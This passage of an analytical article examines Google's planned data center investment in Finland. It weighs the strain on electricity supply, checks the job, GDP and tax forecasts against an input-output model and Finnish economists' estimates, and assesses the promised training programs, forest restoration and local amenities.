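
Tuomela raised the main objection in a letter to Kaleva in October. He wrote that the public had understood that Google would bring its own energy to Finland, but Google had instead been given the output of one Loviisa reactor for 22 years. Finland needs power that doesn't depend on the weather to balance its many wind farms, and it has less of this power than before because imports from Russia have ended and coal plants have closed. He also accused decision-makers of forgetting a demand made in the summer that data centers bring as much energy as they use.

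The reactor's output still goes into the common grid, so Tuomela is wrong that Google's contract takes electricity away from others. But his conclusion still holds, because Google's new servers will use steady power even in the hours when Finland has least to spare, and nobody has yet added an equal amount of steady supply. *Googlen jätti-investointi lupaa työtä ja kasvua* (2026), an editorial in the regional newspaper Ilkka-Pohjalainen published the day after the announcement, made a similar point more cautiously. It welcomed the work and growth but warned that citizens might still end up paying, and that the project would add to the pressure to build nuclear power.

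Manner is concerned about how fast demand could grow. He estimates that data centers could raise Finland's electricity consumption by 20–50% before the end of the 2020s, and he asked where the gas plants or other adjustable production would come from to cover days with little or no wind. The upper end looks too high because it would add 5,000 MW to today's average of about 10,000 MW, while VTT's highest estimate for data center capacity in 2030 is 3,368 MW. Even the lower end would add about 2,000 MW, close to the increase in AFRY's study.

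Defenders of the investment argue that steady demand makes new electricity production profitable. The Rovaniemi newspaper Lapin Kansa acknowledged in its editorial *Googlen jättimäinen investointi syö valtavasti sähköä ja työvoimaa* (2026) that Google will use enormous amounts of electricity, but expected the investment to give Lapland's renewable energy projects new momentum.

The argument is sound for wind power. Wind farms all produce at the same time, so they sell most of their electricity when it is cheap. Suppose the market price averages €50 per MWh, but a wind farm earns only €30 and a new one needs €40 to be worth building, so nobody builds one. A data center that runs around the clock also buys electricity in the windy hours. If demand from enough data centers raises the price in those hours until the average wind farm earns €40, construction starts again.

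But that route works only because the price rises, and all other buyers pay the higher price too. Google can avoid this by agreeing to pay a new wind farm €40 itself. The wind farm then gets built without changing the market price, and Google bears the extra cost. To keep its promise to households, Google would need to sign such contracts before anyone starts building, and for as much electricity as the new data centers will use.

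New wind power would also do little about the 100 hours in AFRY's study. It would lower prices in windy weeks, which might offset part of what the peaks add to a household's yearly bill. The €13 billion plan will raise prices in cold, still hours unless somebody supplies 280–400 MW from plants or storage that can last through a calm week, or Google uses that much less.

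## Jobs, growth and local benefits

Google expects its plan to add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finland's gross domestic product in 2027 and 2028. It also expects building the data centers to support more than 37,000 jobs, about 16,000 of them in construction, with combined pay of €911 million a year. Once the data centers are running, it expects them to support 7,000 jobs a year, at average wages 24% above Finland's median.

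The 7,000 jobs that Google counts as "supported" go well beyond its own hires and include jobs at its suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their pay. Koley obscured this when he promised "thousands of permanent jobs, ranging from engineers to security and catering staff", which sounds like jobs at the data centers. The wage comparison also looks better than it is, because Finland's average full-time wage is more than 10% above the median.

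### How consultants arrive at such numbers

Google did not say in its press release who made these forecasts or how. Its earlier figures for Finland came from consultants. In *Finland's economic opportunities from data centre investments*, Thelle, Sunesen and colleagues (2017) estimated for Google that its Hamina data center contributed €660 million to the economy from 2009 to 2015 and supported 1,600 jobs a year. In a later study, *Inside Finland*, Basalisco, Dahlberg and colleagues (2020) entered Google's spending into an input-output model, the usual tool for such estimates.

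An input-output model is built on national statistics that show how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose Google pays Finnish builders €100 million, and every Finnish company in the chain passes 40% of its income to other Finnish companies, spends 15% on imports and keeps 45% for wages, profits and taxes. Only the last part counts toward GDP:

| € million | Sales | Added to GDP | Imports |
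|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 100 | 45 | 15 |
| Their suppliers | 40 | 18 | 6 |
| The suppliers' suppliers | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Everyone further back | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **167** | **75** | **25** |

If every €100,000 of GDP corresponds to one job, the builders account for 450 direct jobs and their suppliers for 300 indirect jobs. If workers spend €20 million of their wages on Finnish goods and services, the businesses they buy from and those businesses' suppliers add another €15 million of GDP and 150 induced jobs. The total is then €90 million of GDP and 900 jobs, twice the number of direct jobs.

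The sales column shows why some impact studies contain such large sums. Ramboll's study of another Finnish data center defined "total output" as companies' turnover. Turnover counts the concrete twice, first when the supplier sells it and again as part of the builder's price, so output in the example is more than twice GDP.

Deloitte used the same three categories for the €1 billion Hamina expansion, according to Business Finland's *Google announced an expansion of its Hamina data center* (2024). If the new plan's jobs divide in the same way, they come to:

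| Type of job | Hamina expansion, per year | Share | Same share of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,900 | 45% | 16,800 |
| Indirect | 1,650 | 39% | 14,600 |
| Induced | 640 | 15% | 5,700 |

The number of direct jobs is close to the 16,000 construction jobs in Google's forecast, so the new forecast very probably comes from the same kind of model as Deloitte's older one. Google's is more cautious, with about 2,800 jobs per billion euros compared with Deloitte's 4,200 or so.

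All of these job figures are gross. If an electrician who would have wired a hospital in Oulu wires a server hall in Muhos instead, the model counts one supported job, although Finland has no more jobs than before. The model also leaves out any rise in wages or building costs when many projects compete for the same workers, and any spending cuts by households and other companies if the data centers make their electricity more expensive.

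### Two checks on the forecast

Google's contribution to GDP over two years totals €7.2 billion, or 55% of the €13 billion. The other €5.8 billion must leave the country, mainly to pay for imported equipment. A €1 billion shipment of imported servers raises both investment and imports by €1 billion, so it adds nothing to GDP.

The real outflow is probably larger, because the €7.2 billion already includes the indirect and induced effects. At the example's rate of €90 million of GDP for every €100 million spent in Finland, Google would have to spend €8 billion with Finnish companies to add €7.2 billion to GDP. Equipment, mainly servers, accounts for 55–70% of a data center's cost, Industrial Union researcher Matti Roitto told the news agency STT (Demokraatti, *VM:ltä arvio Googlen miljardeista*, 2026). That leaves €3.9 billion to €5.9 billion for everything else. Finnish factories make transformers,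 cables and network equipment, but hardly enough to cover the difference.

The pay figures are more plausible. €911 million a year divided among 16,000 jobs is about €57,000 each, or €47,000 to €48,000 if the total includes employers' contributions of roughly 20%. That is believable for a skilled builder working full time. The 16,000 must also be a yearly average, because if it were the total for both years, only 8,000 people would share each year's €911 million, and they would earn an implausible €114,000 each.

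### What Finnish economists expect

The Finance Ministry estimates that 20–30% of the investment, or €2.6 billion to €3.9 billion, will go to Finnish production, plus some multiplier effects. Janne Huovari, an economist at the ministry, expected the effect on GDP to stay below 1% a year, compared with Google's figure of 1.2%, but still called the investment exceptionally large for Finland. Roitto objected to the headline sum, saying that Google is carrying out a project in Finland with a calculated value of €13 billion, not investing that amount there.

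Google's figures imply about €97,000 of GDP per job, which makes it possible to convert the ministry's estimate into jobs. The last row assumes that the multiplier effects add half as much again:

| | GDP per year | Share of GDP | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | €3.6 billion | 1.2% | 37,000 |
| Ministry's 20–30% alone | €1.3–2.0 billion | 0.4–0.7% | 13,000–20,000 |
| With multiplier effects | €2.0–2.9 billion | 0.7–1.0% | 20,000–30,000 |

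Danske Bank raised its forecast for Finland's economic growth in 2027 from 1.4% to 2.1% after Google's announcement, according to Lenta.ru's *Экономике Финляндии предрекли рост благодаря миллиардам от Google* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The added 0.7 percentage points are worth about €2.1 billion.

Two Finnish research institutes, Etla and Labore, also raised their economic forecasts in September and expected Google's investment to add to growth soon. Labore now forecasts 1.6% growth in 2027, up from 1.2%, and Etla forecasts 1.9%, according to Demokraatti's *Etla ja Labore korjaavat talousennusteitaan* (2026). The investment is only one reason, as exports and household spending are also recovering.

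Neither institute expects the boost to build up in 2028. Labore left its forecast for that year at 1.5%, and Etla expects 1.4%. This makes sense because growth is the change in GDP from one year to the next. If Google's spending raises GDP by 1% in both 2027 and 2028, it adds a percentage point to growth in the first year and nothing in the second. It then subtracts a point in 2029, unless construction continues at the same pace. The halts at Muhos and Kajaani could delay some of the effect beyond 2027.

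This kind of growth also creates fewer jobs than usual. In December the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, named data centers and defense among the investments supporting the Finnish economy. But it expected the job market to improve only gradually because growth was concentrated in industries that need a lot of capital, according to Demokraatti's *OECD* (2026). Even 37,000 jobs would be less than 1.5% of the roughly 2.6 million in Finland.

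### Whether there are enough builders

The number of new construction jobs depends on what the builders would otherwise be doing. Erno Mähönen, a specialist at the employment ministry, said many builders are out of work, so any construction project would noticeably raise employment. Etla expected unemployment to reach a record before it started to fall. If 60% of Google's 16,000 builders would otherwise have had no job, the project would add a net 9,600 jobs, far more than it would in a boom.

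Sixteen thousand workers is a lot for a thinly populated region. Finnish construction employs about 170,000 people, so Google would need almost a tenth of them, mostly at sites where the local workforce is small. Unemployed workers in other trades and cities, such as bricklayers in Helsinki, can't fill jobs for electricians in Kajaani. In Lapland, hotels and holiday villages compete for the same crews. Lapin Kansa, which is published there, warned in its editorial that Google would absorb so much labor that tourism construction might slow down.

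Government minister Talvitie was more optimistic, saying that northern Finland already has much of the expertise, and expected Google to boost all education in the north (Kallio, 2026, *Ministeri Talvitien mukaan Google antaa sysäyksen kaikelle koulutukselle pohjoisessa*). But new training will come too late for most of the work in 2027, since a vocational qualification usually takes two to three years. Google's contractors will probably bring in crews from southern Finland and abroad. Some of those workers' pay will leave the region with them, and modelling that pay as spent in Finland will overstate the induced jobs.

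The delay at two sites may help, because Google will need fewer builders at once if it builds in Hamina first and in the north later.

### How many people will work at the data centers

In 2024 about 400 people worked at the Hamina data center, including contractors. They included computer technicians, electrical and mechanical engineers, guards, caterers and maintenance staff. Google expected the €1 billion expansion to add 100 full-time jobs. For a larger comparison, it announced a $17 billion data center campus in the US state of Georgia in early December 2026 with 450 long-term jobs, according to Eastmoney's *谷歌今日宣布投资170亿美元* (2026). Applied to the Finnish plan, these give:

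| Guide | People on site per €1 billion | For €13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hamina in 2024, after €3.5 billion of investment | 114 | 1,500 |
| The Hamina expansion | 100 | 1,300 |
| Georgia | 31 | 400 |

The lower end is more likely, because AI servers cost far more than older ones but take no more technicians to replace when they break. At Hamina's ratio of about 60 people per building, one building at each northern site would employ around 180 people in total. The real number should be somewhat higher, because each new site needs a minimum staff. For example, keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people. A reasonable guess for the first years is roughly 100 people at each northern site.

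*How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) found much the same in the United States, where large data centers often employ thousands of people during construction but only dozens to a few hundred afterward. In *Googlen Suomi-sijoituksissa on aimo annos optimismia* (Kiuttu and Vainio, 2026), Roitto called Google's estimate of direct jobs overoptimistic and said data centers don't usually employ many people.

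Google's forecast of 7,000 jobs implies that each of the 400 to 1,500 people on site would support between 4 and 17 jobs elsewhere. Some of those jobs are plausible, since a data center buys a lot of electricity, maintenance and security. Google said its presence in Hamina supported more than 600 Finnish suppliers between 2023 and 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how much it bought from each one.

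For its own Finnish data centers, Microsoft forecasts fewer permanent jobs relative to construction work than Google does. Microsoft (2026) expects 12,650 construction-related local jobs in 2026–2028 and 725 once the data centers are operating. The construction jobs pay about €54,000 each, so each is probably a year's work for one person. Measured the same way, Google's construction forecast is 74,000 years of work. Microsoft therefore expects 6 permanent jobs for every 100 years of construction work, compared with Google's 9. At Microsoft's ratio, Google's investment would support 4,200 permanent jobs instead of 7,000, though Google may simply count more of its supply chain.

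Kallio (2026) reports in *Uudet luvut julki* that VTT, the state research center, also expects thousands of jobs in data centers, but VTT's study covers Finland's whole data center industry.

Data centers in the United States raised employment by 4% in cities and had little effect on rural economies, according to Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*. Cities have more of the specialized companies that a data center hires. If the same pattern holds in Finland, much of the benefit of the investment in Muhos will go to Oulu, about 35 km away, and Vaala has the weakest prospects of attracting suppliers. But Vaala has fewer than 3,000 residents, so even 100 well-paid jobs would matter a great deal there, provided that the people who take them move to the municipality rather than commute.

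### Property tax and corporate tax

The Finnish Tax Administration collects all the main taxes and passes on the municipalities' share.

Property tax is the most dependable income for the four municipalities, because they keep all of it and it doesn't depend on profits. Each municipality sets its own rates within legal limits. At 1%, near the lower limit for ordinary buildings, every €100 million of taxable value brings in €1 million a year. In Muhos that would be about €110 per resident. But official formulas set the taxable value based on a building's type, size and age, and it can be far below what the building cost to build. The taxable value also excludes the servers, the most expensive part of the investment.

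Corporate tax revenue is harder to predict. The rate is 20%, and the government has decided to cut it to 18% from 2027. The state keeps most of the money, and municipalities share the rest, largely according to where companies have their employees. The Finnish data center is paid by another company in the group for running the servers, not by Google's customers for searches or advertising. That payment typically covers its costs plus a small margin, and Finland taxes only the margin.

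If the Finnish company owns the servers, the data centers in the €13 billion plan might cost it about €2 billion a year, mostly because the equipment loses value. Assuming a 5% margin on those costs, it would report a profit of €100 million and pay €18 million in tax. If a foreign Google company owns the servers, the Finnish company's costs would be closer to €460 million and its tax about €4 million. A host country may therefore be able to tax only a small part of the income from a large data center. Huovari also expected most of the money from running the services to go abroad.

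| Tax | Who receives it | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | The municipality with the building | €1 million a year per €100 million of taxable value |
| Corporate tax | The state, with a share for municipalities | €4–18 million a year |
| Municipal income tax | The municipality where the worker lives | Up to €0.4 million a year per 100 workers |
| Electricity tax | The state | €56–78 million a year |

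The third row assumes pay of €50,000 and a municipal tax rate of 8%, before deductions. The fourth uses the general electricity tax rate and the 2.5–3.5 TWh a year that the plan is likely to add to demand. On these figures, the state would earn several times more from electricity tax than from tax on profits, and the municipalities would get none of the electricity tax.

The industry's totals are much larger because they include taxes that suppliers and workers pay. The Finnish Data Center Association's *Datakeskustoimialan potentiaali Suomessa* (2025) put the tax revenue from operating data centers at €100 million in 2025 and €400 million in 2030, plus a cumulative €1.7 billion from construction by 2030. Construction taxes come to about a fifth of the output in that estimate. Applying the same share to the amount the Finance Ministry expects to reach Finnish production would give €0.5 billion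 to €0.8 billion in tax over two years. Like the jobs figure, this is a gross figure, since builders would have paid some of the tax on other projects.

### The €31 million and the training programs

The €31 million that Google will spend over four years is only 0.24% of €13 billion, but it equals about €115 a year for each of the roughly 67,000 residents of the four municipalities, or about €80 without the €10 million reserved for research and innovation.

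Google also promised to train people:

- More than 4,400 workers across the country will learn AI skills through a fund run by Google.org, the company's charity. Local partners include the universities of applied sciences Oamk, in Oulu, and Xamk, in southeastern Finland.
- Up to 100 students will prepare for data center careers in a one-year program with EKAMI, a vocational college near Hamina.
- Students nationwide will get a year of premium study tools and AI assistants such as Gemini Live.

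The program with EKAMI is the most closely tied to jobs, and its 100 places match the number of people Google planned to hire for the Hamina expansion, but it is at the opposite end of the country from the new sites. The free year of Gemini will be useful to students but is also a way for Google to win future customers. Koley counted the worker training and the student program as part of the €31 million, so they may not be funded on top of it.

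Google will also support municipal energy projects, including energy-saving renovations to public buildings, lights for ski and running trails, and backup power for emergency, health and water services. Backup power could be very valuable to a rural municipality after a winter storm.

The largest local benefit may be the waste heat that Google agreed in 2024 to give Hamina's utility for free. Google didn't include it in the €31 million. If that heat replaced 80,000 MWh a year from wood chips at €39.60 per MWh, the town would save about €3.2 million a year on fuel, before paying for pipes and heat pumps. An equal share of the €31 million would bring Hamina €1.9 million a year, and only for four years.

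### Restored forests, saunas and piers

Google will use only native species to restore the former forestry land next to its sites. It wants to bring back native forest, peatland and wetland and to protect the routes animals use to move between habitats. In Finland, such work often means filling in old drainage ditches to rewet bogs and thinning planted pines so other trees can grow. Google will donate any profit from selective felling to local initiatives. It also promised accessible trails, public saunas, and piers for fishing and swimming.

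Restoration could benefit many species, because drained commercial forest is poor habitat for them and Google has more land than it needs for buildings. Google did not announce an area or budget for restoration, so its scale cannot be compared with the more than 500 hectares of forest the company has felled at Muhos and Kajaani. Restored bogs also take decades to recover, so the full benefits would come long after the forest was lost.

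People in Muhos and Vaala were divided about the saunas and piers Google had promised. One description of the offer, which Harjumaa (2026) put in the headline of *Googlen lupaamat rantasaunat ja uimalaiturit jakavat mielipiteitä Muhoksella ja Vaalassa*, was "pelkkää pehmittelyä", roughly "just softening people up". Others declined to give an opinion. The article appeared the day after the announcement, when the news in Muhos was still mostly about jobs and money and the authorities had not yet stopped the work.
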